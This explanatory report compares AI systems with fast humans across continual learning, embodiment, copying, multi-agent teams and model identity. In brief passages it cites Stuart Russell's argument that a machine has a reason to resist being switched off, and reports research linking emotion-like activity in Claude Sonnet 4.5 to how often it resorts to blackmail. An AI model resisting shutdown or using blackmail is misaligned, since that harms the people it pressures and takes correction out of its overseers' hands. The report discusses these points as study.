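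Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from October 2026, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that resets a few little-used units at a time. The algorithm's best-known results concern a related problem, in which a network trained for too long can no longer learn new things. Curing forgetting in a model with trillions of weights would take further work.

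None of this has yet produced a leading commercial model that keeps learning on the job as an employee does. Some researchers had expected one by now. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and Amodei said early that year that there was a good chance of solving it within one or two years. In September, Patel asked what technical problem might prevent superintelligence by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said that continual learning might remain unsolved and models might still generalize poorly, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, agreed that these were the most likely obstacles.

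Others think the problem will fade without a special solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners. Developers also have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Hostile users could otherwise teach the model to misbehave, and tests before release would mean less if it changed every day afterwards.

### A worker who cannot learn

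Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that the lack of continual learning was the main reason to expect slow progress. Employers value people largely because they improve, and Patel had found it hard to get humanlike work out of models that didn't improve. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that AI companies' behavior supported his view, since there would be little point in paying experts to train models in advance to use every piece of office software if the models would soon teach themselves on the job.

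A person who had to study every public program on the internet before becoming a competent developer would never start work. A company can afford to train a model that way because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. For common tasks, wasteful training therefore makes little difference to the customer.

The answer works less well for tasks that are rare or that nobody can repeat. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem from the same starting point, and a program can score every attempt. But a Senate campaign or a new company takes months or years to produce results, and nobody can rerun it to find out which decisions mattered. Patel argued in June that a machine could master this kind of work only if it learned from very little experience.

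In November he changed his forecast. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His view of current models has not changed. GPT-6, he said, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But if AI systems did most AI research, the field might advance as much in a single year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems could be as general as people. They might also discover a better way of learning.

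This is consistent with his argument from June as long as researchers can measure learning ability on a computer. Patel suggests timing how quickly a system masters a game it has never seen, or testing whether a system trained only on text from 1700 or earlier could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objects that turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat is most of the work. ARC-AGI-3 gives her some support. Its designers wanted it to measure learning from scratch, but within four months there was reason to suspect that a model had been trained for that kind of test.

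Sutskever would try to build a learner directly. He points out that people know rather little and learn what they need, so a human being isn't an AGI in the sense of a system that can already do everything. He imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a very able 15-year-old and can then learn to be a doctor or a programmer. Such a system would fit the description of a fast human much better than today's models do.

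### What children do differently

Dupoux and his co-authors propose a design for such a learner, with two learning systems. System A learns by observing, as babies do with speech. At a few months old, babies can tell apart speech sounds from many languages, and between 6 and 12 months they get better at the sounds of their own language and worse at others. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they find out how to walk. A third part, System M, switches between the two based on signals such as surprise and uncertainty. It might switch a child from watching a friend play with a toy to trying it.

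In language models, pre-training roughly corresponds to learning by observation, and much of post-training roughly corresponds to learning by action. Engineers act as System M, since they choose the data and decide when one stage ends and the next begins. Dupoux and colleagues want to build that role into the machine.

Dupoux and his co-authors would design it by imitating evolution. In an inner loop, an agent lives a simulated life, and its Systems A and B learn under the control of a fixed System M. In an outer loop, a program scores the whole life and adjusts the starting design for the next generation. This would take a lot of computation, because each complete life gives the outer loop only one result, and the outer loop might need millions of lives, each with millions of experiences. The proposal is a sketch that has not been turned into a working system, and Dupoux and his co-authors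 think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. They wrote this in March, when leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so their forecast deserves less weight than their diagnosis.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik also takes children as the standard in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), which uses the stories of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, visitors promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers improve it with vegetables and meat. Gopnik, who had applied the tale to AI before, compares the companies' algorithms to the stone. The public supplies the writing, the ratings of answers and the well-chosen questions.

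Children, in contrast, find things out by experiment. In a 2014 study, Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed people a box that played music when certain blocks, or sometimes two blocks together, were on it. Four- and five-year-olds picked up the two-block rule more readily than adults, who tended to assume that each block worked alone. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that language models had the same bias as the adults.

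A whole brain emulation would need as little experience to learn as the person it copied, if its builders had captured how the brain's connections change as well as how strong they are. But it would still have to wait for that experience. An emulation that edited Patel's videos and ran at 1,000 times human speed might need his comments on fifty episodes to learn his taste, and he would still record them at his usual pace.

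## What a body contributes to intelligence

A toddler finds out what a cup is by grasping it, drinking from it and dropping it. A language model has only read about cups, or at most seen pictures of them. People who think this difference matters make four claims, which they often run together:

- Nobody can acquire concepts without a body.
- Nobody can go on thinking without one.
- Only something with a body can have goals and feelings of its own.
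- A mind without a body can't do much in the world.

The biologist Francisco Varela, with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, argued for the claim about concepts in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They held that perceiving is something an animal does, and cited a 1963 experiment with kittens raised mostly in the dark. During their hours in the light, one kitten in each pair walked around pulling a carousel while the other rode in its basket and saw much the same things. The walkers learned to guide themselves by sight, but the riders neither put out their paws to meet a surface nor avoided a drop until they had moved freely for a few days.

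The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that even an adult's thinking depends on a body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that when a person walks into a room, bodily needs and skills make a chair stand out as somewhere to sit, so the person doesn't search a list of facts for the relevant ones. Andy Clark, another philosopher, makes the milder claim that we do much of our thinking with our bodies and the things around us. For example, Tetris players can turn a falling piece with a button in about 0.3 seconds, but they take about a second to turn it in their heads.

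The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Being You* (2021) that brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and that emotions are how a brain perceives its body's condition. Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots around 1990, thought researchers should start with movement, because evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and react than it later took to produce language and chess.

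### Color without sight

People blind from birth are a good test of the claim about concepts, because they can learn about color only from other people. John Locke thought they could never understand it.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and color. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color. Color was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words, so if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on color. They seem instead to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. They can infer a polar bear's shape well this way, but not that it is white.

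Blind people are better at explaining the colors of objects than at naming them. In Kim, Aheimer and colleagues' *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow. But like sighted people, they expected two stop signs to match in color and two books not to. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes another part of the study, in which people imagined an island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems used for power. Both groups made similar guesses about whether the next object of each kind would be the same color, though nobody could have heard these objects described before.

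*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4. Each judged how many colors objects such as a fairy tale book or an instruction manual were likely to have. On average, a blind person's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. GPT-4 explained one answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although it had no visual experience.

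GPT-4 can also state many of the arbitrary color facts that blind people tend to miss, such as that aardvarks are brown and axolotls pink. Hauptman and colleagues suspect that it may rely on its enormous memory, while blind people reason from an object's purpose. Both learned a lot about color without sight, but these experiments don't test whether anyone could learn from words what red looks like.

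### What text conveys about the world

A model trained only on text is a harder test, because it has no senses at all.

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tried to convert the lists for color words into positions in a color space, where colors that look alike are close together. With three language models, a simple formula accounted for about 75 percentage points more of the variation in position than it did when they shuffled the colors. But counts of which words occur near each color word scored 70 to 72 points, so most of the information was available from those counts alone.

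The same dispute has arisen over maps. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of almost 40,000 places into Llama 2 and tried to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. Their predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation, but only 36 percent for places within New York City.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the exercise without a language model, using fixed lists of numbers that summarize which words occur together. These accounted for 50 to 59 percent. Most of Llama 2's advantage came from putting places in the right country, and no method was good at ordering places within a country. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that this works because how often two place names occur together depends mostly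 on how far apart the places are. The text of writers who have traveled, or read others who have, therefore contains rough information about where places are.

Knowing the layout of a room is more useful if you can imagine standing in it. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave models written descriptions of rooms. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 percent of questions about stated facts, but only about a quarter of those that required it to take a viewpoint or convert directions. *SpatialText* (2026) found similar failures and concluded that models rely on statistical shortcuts instead of coherent mental maps.

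That conclusion is premature, because people did no better in a small trial by Pan and colleagues. Native speakers of eight languages, given only the text, got none of the viewpoint questions right. They probably ran out of working memory, but the models had the whole description in their context windows, so they may have failed for a different reason. Reasoning step by step raised DeepSeek's score by 32 points. The test also left out the leading models of late 2026.

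Models have been weakest at judging bodily experience. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words that people had already rated. GPT-4's ratings had a typical correlation with people's of 0.77 for qualities such as pleasantness and size, but 0.57 for how much we experience something through a particular sense or part of the body. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on visual qualities, perhaps because it had also trained on images, though the two models differed in other ways too. Some of the weakness may be easy to repair. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites research in which extra training on a sample of human ratings made models substantially better at rating sensory and bodily experience.

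Models also differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models what came to mind for words such as "justice". People often mention feelings and inner states, but the models did so less and gave more word associations. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, although two groups of people would agree almost perfectly. Larger models were no closer to the human pattern. But when asked how strongly a word relates to emotion, color or social life, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, against 0.89 for people. The models have most of this knowledge but don't use it unprompted as people do.

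The claim that nobody can acquire concepts without a body is too strong. A body seems to affect which parts of a concept come to mind first, and some details are hard to learn from text. Neither would be an obstacle for a whole brain emulation, which would start with concepts the original person had acquired through having a body.

### Thinking without moving

In 1946, the anesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyze him completely with curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles, while a machine breathed for him. He thought clearly throughout, and afterwards he accurately reported what people had said and done around him. This was evidence against the view, held by some psychologists at the time, that thinking was a kind of silent speech made up of tiny throat movements.

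Longer paralysis doesn't stop thought either. After a stroke in 1995, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could communicate only by blinking his left eye. An assistant recited the alphabet, and Bauby blinked at the letter he wanted. He wrote a book this way, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, at about one word every two minutes, or 300 times more slowly than people speak. He composed and memorized each passage before the assistant arrived.

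Bauby had spent 43 years in a working body, so children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles from early life, are a better test of whether thinking has to develop through movement. In 2002, Johannes Sieratzki and Bencie Woll found that young children who had never walked were learning grammar at least as early as other children. However, most could use their hands, and all could feel.

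This evidence counts heavily against the idea that thinking requires movement. It bears less on Dreyfus's version, because a paralyzed person still has a heartbeat, pain and hunger, and so a body that makes some things matter more than others. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes processes that are necessary for understanding from those that contribute without being necessary. Clark's examples are mostly of the second kind. Turning a Tetris piece with a button helps, but a player who can't press it can still play, only more slowly.

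### Hunger, fatigue, boredom and fear

A human brain normally receives signals from a stomach, lungs and skin, so Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for emulation includes a simulated body. If this body ran at the same speed as the brain, an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would get hungry about every 18 seconds and need 29 seconds of sleep after every 58 seconds awake. Its operators could probably remove the hunger, but removing sleep would be riskier because the brain also sorts memories during sleep.

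A language model has no body that needs food or rest, so someone who imagines it as a fast human will make some bad predictions and give some bad advice.

Police negotiators often wait, because a man who has barricaded himself in a house gets tired and hungry. Waiting would not wear down an AI agent, which can work as long as it has power and a task. Managers rotate security staff between jobs because people who watch a screen for rare events start to miss more of them within half an hour. A model that examines each X-ray in a new context window should be as careful with the ten-thousandth as with the first. Fines and prison sentences deter people partly because people fear discomfort and shame, and software has no obvious equivalent.

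Drives are also useful. A bored engineer who has tried the same repair eight times looks for another approach, whereas an AI agent may keep repeating it unless it has been trained or told when to stop. And a machine without fear may still resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on that doesn't depend on feelings.

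A system doesn't need a body to have goals in this sense, since a chess program pursues checkmate without one. Seth's claim is about goals that matter to the system itself, and we can't tell from behavior alone whether a machine has any. A robot vacuum that returns to its charger when its battery runs low acts as if it were hungry, but few people think it feels anything.

Language models sometimes act as if they had emotions. According to Barenholtz, Anthropic researchers found activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predicts which emotion a character in a story is feeling and also affects how often the model resorts to blackmail. Barenholtz shows that the prediction is weak evidence of anything like a feeling, because on similar stories that never named the emotion, word statistics alone ranked a story with a given emotion above one without it 84 to 88 percent of the time. But this result does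 not explain away the activity's effect on behavior. A forecaster has to look at how a particular model behaves, because neither human psychology nor the lack of a body predicts it reliably.

Future systems might have something closer to drives. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) suggest building in pain and pleasure signals as a basis for artificial emotions, which could help guide a system's decisions. Engineers would then choose which drives a machine had, and could include a dislike of damage but not boredom.

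### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so these skills are highly refined and we use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and Moravec thought it felt hard because we are not yet very good at it.

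Another explanation is that machines have had much more data to learn from in some fields than in others. People have written trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press on a wet plate. Brooks argued in 2025 that video can't fill this gap, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and a camera doesn't record what they detect. If the problem is a lack of data, robots should improve quickly once enough of them are at work, but progress should be slower if the skills themselves are unusually complicated.

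The paradox still held in late 2026. AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, but folding laundry at a normal pace was still only a forecast. According to Patel's summary of their discussion, Erdil expects that by 2027 AIs will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. For reading and writing, Amodei gives AI a speed advantage of 10 to 100 times. Erdil also expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

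A household robot's body can slow it down even when a person is controlling it. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo, a 1X employee was controlling it remotely, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A smarter or faster mind would have helped only a little, because the employee already knew how to load a dishwasher.

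Driverless cars have come much further. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving over half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers have. But California barred the cars from freeways that month, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction.

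Driverless cars support the explanation based on data, since Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles to learn from. But driving is also a simpler physical problem than housework. A car has only a steering wheel, an accelerator and brakes to control, and its main task is to avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to handle objects all day, many of which bend, slip or break. Once either machine can react in time, it has little use for thinking a hundred times faster than a person. A driverless car's advantage over even a fast human driver is that it never gets drunk, sleepy or distracted.

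### Whether a computer connection is enough

In Amodei's account, a body is equipment that a mind can use. His "powerful AI" has no body of its own, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and might design new ones for itself.

This is clearly enough for work that people already do remotely, but the case is less convincing for physical work, because somebody has to build the equipment. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, most of them arms fixed in place in factories. Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses would have roughly one for every ten inhabitants. It could also pay people to do physical work, but they would work at human speed. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the form and scale of AI's interfaces with the world will matter greatly, though they leave robotics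 out of their forecasts.

Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence can be separated. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies that make researchers overconfident. Her doubt applies most strongly to jobs that mix judgment with touch. A nurse feeling a patient's abdomen decides where to press next based on what the last press revealed, so it would be hard to have one worker do the pressing and another do the thinking.

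Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesize that a general intelligence must have a body, though having one may not be enough. Their main reason is that every example people agree on, human or animal, has a body. This is weak evidence, since all those examples are also made of cells and descend from a common ancestor. They define "embodied" broadly enough to include a simulated system, if it senses and acts on its surroundings in a continuous loop and keeps its identity over time. An agent that runs commands on a computer and reads the results already meets part of that definition. They allow that language models may be showing "simulated" general intelligence, but they offer no test to distinguish it from actual general intelligence.

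### How little people can say

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thinks our bodies matter for a different reason, which is that they let so little out. In *The Atomic Human* (2024), he estimates that a person can communicate about 2,000 bits a minute, while a computer can send about 600 billion:

600 billion ÷ 2,000 = 300 million

That is about the difference between walking pace and the speed of light. Lawrence's extreme case is Bauby, who could communicate only around six bits a minute, but he thinks everyone is locked in to some degree, because our brains do far more than we can put into words.

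In his view, this limit shaped human intelligence. Since we can't transmit everything we know, we have to compress it into ideas that other people can unpack. A farmer who says "a storm is coming" leaves out thousands of details about the clouds and wind, and the listener fills in what matters. This works only if each person understands well what the other already knows and wants. Computers can send the raw measurements, so they haven't needed deep abstractions or the ability to guess what is in another mind.

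The obvious reply is that language models learn from what people have written. That text already contains words like "storm", "justice" and "momentum", along with many examples of how to use them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the closely related point that models exploit the connection between human words and human experience without having that connection themselves. On this account, a model can use abstractions that it would have had no need to invent itself.

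The reply is a good one for today's systems, which also mostly communicate in words. The thousands of agents that worked on the Navier-Stokes problem sent each other written messages rather than raw internal data. But the reply doesn't show that people could follow the new abstractions future systems would form, especially if those systems trained on less human text and exchanged information directly.

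But Lawrence may overstate the role of narrow communication. Dogs can tell each other even less than we can, and they have not developed deeper abstractions as a result. Learning also requires compression. A language model can't store every sentence of its training text word for word, so it predicts better if it finds patterns that cover many cases. A machine could therefore need abstractions even if it never had to explain itself to anyone, though they might be ones no person would have chosen.

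## Copying, pausing and sharing experience

When an experienced engineer retires, her employer loses most of what she knows, because even a year of handover notes would contain only a small part of it. If she were a program, her employer could copy her, memories included, and run the copy on another computer, which would be impossible with a person, however fast she thought.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. The last column below, added for this report, shows whether a person would gain the same advantage just by running faster.

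| Advantage | What it allows | Would a faster person have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Yes |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking more in the same time, through faster steps or more of them at once | Yes for faster steps, no for more at once |
| Working memory and memorization | Holding far more in mind, and memorizing large parts of the internet | No |
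| Substrate independence | Moving to another computer, perhaps even while running | No |
| Lossless replication | Making exact copies and backups, and stopping and resuming at will | No |
| Sharing of experience | Replaying what another system went through, or adopting what it learned | Only through words and demonstrations |

A language model computes each token separately, so an operator could stop it between two tokens, use the hardware for something else and resume a year later. As Shanahan points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the pause would not affect what the model wrote. A brain can't stop like this because it has to keep pace with its surroundings, as it does when someone is driving. But circumstances can change while an agent is paused. If it stops for a week while booking a flight, the seat may be gone when it resumes. Restoring a backup doesn't reverse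 what an agent has already done, either. If an agent picks up a bad habit on Tuesday, its owner can restore Monday's version but can't recall the emails it sent on Tuesday.

Copies can also combine what they learn. Suppose two copies of a network start with a certain weight at 1.0 and train on different examples, which raise it by 0.2 in one copy and by 0.4 in the other. Software can average the changes and set the weight to 1.3 in both, so each copy benefits from examples it never saw. Developers already spread training over many chips this way. It works because the copies start out identical, whereas the same weight would have a different function in a network with a different history.

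Someone else's experience can also mislead. Genewein and colleagues note that watching is sometimes not enough to learn how to make decisions. A hospital's records might show that patients who received a certain drug died more often, but omit that the doctor gave it only to those who looked sickest. A system that learned from the records alone might conclude that the drug was dangerous.

A language model's weights are fixed in ordinary use, so its running copies can share new experience only as text or other data. The owners of a whole brain emulation could copy, pause and restore it. But once two copies had spent a year apart, merging their memories would be much harder than making the copies, and nobody knows whether it would be possible.

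### One fast mind or a thousand copies

Suppose a company can run one humanlike mind at 1,000 times normal speed for an hour, or 1,000 copies of it at normal speed for an hour. Either way it gets 1,000 hours of thinking, which is about half a working year.

A proof might have 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If a mathematician has to try ten ideas at every step, at an hour each, and only the tenth works, the proof takes 1,000 hours. The fast mind finishes it in one hour. Ten of the copies can try the ten ideas at once, while the other 990 have nothing to do. The copies therefore finish one step an hour and need 100 hours for the whole proof.

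The fast mind would also take an hour to review 2,000 scientific papers that each need half an hour's reading. The copies can read all the papers in the same time, but each copy will have read only two. If each writes a 200-word summary, a single copy would need 14 hours to read all the summaries at four words a second. Working in groups of ten is quicker, with one copy in each group merging ten summaries into one. Each round of merging takes about 12 minutes, and three rounds reduce 1,000 summaries to one, so the copies finish after about an hour and 35 minutes.

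That is nearly as fast, but each round discards nine tenths of the text. If the 12th paper and the 1,700th relied on the same faulty data, the fast mind might notice because it would have read both, which no copy would have done. A single fast language model would have less of this advantage. At 8,000 words each, the papers would come to about 21 million tokens, far more than the leading models' context windows hold, so it too would have to work from notes.

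In principle, the fast mind can do anything the copies can by taking their jobs one at a time, provided that it remembers enough and doesn't have to wait for anyone. The copies can't do everything the fast mind can, because they get more work done at once but don't speed up a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. In practice, copies are much easier to buy than speed. A customer in late 2026 can get perhaps 40 times the usual speed, and only from some models, whereas OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem.

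Copies can help with a proof when most of the work is looking for an idea. In the summer of 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se pustila do řešení Riemannovy hypotézy*, a research version of Claude tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis without success. It then directed about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Thirty explored directions that led nowhere, 13 suggested ideas, 13 checked results, two helped write the paper and two developed the central argument. The team raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie where Riemann predicted from about 42 percent to 67 percent, though the full hypothesis wasn't proved until November. The mathematician Youness Lamzouri then confirmed the team's progress by a more intuitive route and took it further (Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*).

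### Teams that share the same blind spots

In 1907, Francis Galton reported that visitors to a fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their guesses varied widely but the median was within 0.8 percent of the truth. The high and low guesses largely cancelled out. Copies of one model tend to be wrong in the same direction, so combining their answers cancels out less of the error.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 copies of 13 small open models. One task was to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten or so. If N copies answer separately and software averages their answers, the expected squared error on a question is:

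squared error = b² + σ²/N

Here b is the error that all the copies share, and σ² measures how much their answers vary around it. Averaging shrinks only the second part. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the shared part made up about 87 percent of the squared error. If we set one copy's squared error at 1, then for 30 copies:

0.87 + 0.13/30 = 0.874

The square root of 0.874 is 0.935, so the typical error falls by only 6.5 percent, close to the measured 6 percent. Without shared errors, it would fall by 82 percent.

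Voting did little better. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34 percent of the time and at least one of 30 copies was right 54 percent of the time, but a vote almost always picked the model's usual answer, right or wrong. Letting copies read each other's answers and revise their own raised accuracy by about 27 points, and reading one other copy's answer helped as much as reading 29. Much of that gain probably came from a second chance to reason, because most of the models had to answer before reasoning in the test. Leading models that reason first should gain less from that second chance.

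A formula from survey statistics shows how little a crowd of similar judges adds. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then N judges are worth only this many independent ones:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.9 between answers from the same model and 0.6 between answers from different models. At those rates, 1,000 copies of one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges, and 1,000 different models are equivalent to 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At the middle of that range, 1,000 forecasters are equivalent to about five independent ones, so human crowds also stop improving sooner than people tend to assume. The comparison between models and humans is rough because the human figure comes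 from a different kind of question.

Mixing models helps, but not reliably. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

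Shared errors matter less in fields such as mathematics, where software can check the answers and one correct copy is enough.

### The cost of working together

Copies also have to tell each other what they have found. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and computing budget for each. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, teams with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On web research, the best kind of team did 9.2 percent better. But on a planning game in which each move limited the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. The literature review and the proof differ in the same way. Each agent in a team had only part of the budget and had to condense what it knew into messages, which left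 less for planning.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already do more than 45 percent of a task. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in results. Errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody reviewed their results, but about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed them.

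Some reported successes of teams come from calling the model more often. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) points out that a team with a planner, a worker and a critic calls the model two or three times for every call by a single agent. With equal numbers of calls, the team had no advantage. However, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found that small models under a good coordinator could beat a much larger model at tasks that require many tools. Kim and colleagues had found such tasks especially bad for teams. Both findings can be right because Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same model, while Żywot and colleagues gave the single agent a bigger one.

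### Whether one person is the right yardstick

A February 2026 essay in The Conversation objects to comparing AI with an individual, because discoveries depend on shared methods, institutions and a language that people have refined over thousands of years. Beating one person at an exam is therefore weak evidence that AI has surpassed human intelligence. The essay adds that AI systems can't take part in this shared work because they process information in isolation and don't cooperate.

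The first half of the objection is right, and it also counts against describing machine intelligence as a fast human. One person running at 1,000 times normal speed, with no colleagues and no library, would not reinvent modern physics in an hour, or probably in a lifetime. The second half is out of date, because the agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem cooperated throughout, and language models already learn from the written record of human collaboration.

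Groups of machines might organize themselves better than groups of people do. Large companies have layers of managers partly because nobody can talk to 50,000 employees. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could come close to doing so, and that automated companies might develop goals and plans distinct from those of the agents in them.

But Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human groups to two things: people work in parallel, and they specialize. Copies can work in parallel, but the researchers regard it as an open question whether near-identical agents can gain much more than that from working together. They note that today's specialized agents often differ only in their prompts. The essay's argument is stronger here too. It says that about 80 percent of online text is in just ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. A million copies of a model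 trained on that text would have less varied outlooks than a million people, even if the copies did far more work.

### Which part of the system would be the person

A manager who imagines an AI system as a fast employee pictures one individual, but a language model may be holding millions of conversations at once. Suppose that a user has a conversation with three replies. A data center in New York runs model A to produce the first, one in Texas runs model A for the second, and one in California runs the cheaper model B for the third. The number of individuals the user has talked to depends on what we count:

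- If the individual is a piece of hardware, there were three.
- If it is a virtual instance, meaning one model's part in one conversation on whatever hardware, there were two.
- If it is the thread, meaning the conversation passed on from one instance to the next, there was one.
- If it is the model, there were two, and both were also talking to everyone else.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favors the thread. He rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one conversation to another to have a single set of beliefs. He also rejects the hardware, because one chip serves many users and one conversation moves between chips. He compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which we think of as a single real thing even though it is also spread over many machines. *Are LLMs persisting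 interlocutors* repeats this example.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that software could switch between two models at every token, and the text would probably still make sense. If a thread can survive this, it seems to be little more than a transcript. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion, because each step of the computation has too little psychological connection to the next.

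Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend the virtual instance. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to produce later tokens. By its 101st token, the mid-sized model Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier in the text. Beckmann and Butlin think this is a much richer connection than the transcript alone. The model does build on its own earlier processing, but the stored results add no information to the transcript and the weights, because software could delete the results and recompute them from both.

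Shanahan doubts that a model's "I" must always refer to the same thing. If a model says "I am still learning", "I" can only refer to the underlying model, because nothing the user says will change the weights during the conversation. If the model claimed to feel happy in another conversation an hour ago and now denies having said so, "I" refers only to the current conversation.

Instances of a model share a character but not their memories. A trick that fools one will probably fool them all, but telling one a secret does not tell the others. Emulations would raise a different problem, because a thousand copies of one engineer would all remember signing the same contract and owning the same house.

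### Whether faster experience counts for more

Nobody knows whether any of these machines could have experiences. If one did, running it at 1,000 times normal speed for an hour might give it one hour of experience or about 42 days.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider an emulation that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain. Each second on the clock would contain about 17 minutes of subjective time. If a court sentenced the emulation to four years in prison, four calendar years would contain 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would be over in 35 hours. If it and a human were both in pain, it might need help more urgently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. Subjective length depends on how fast the brain runs, not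 on how long the experience seems, so an hour that feels like two to a bored person is still one hour.

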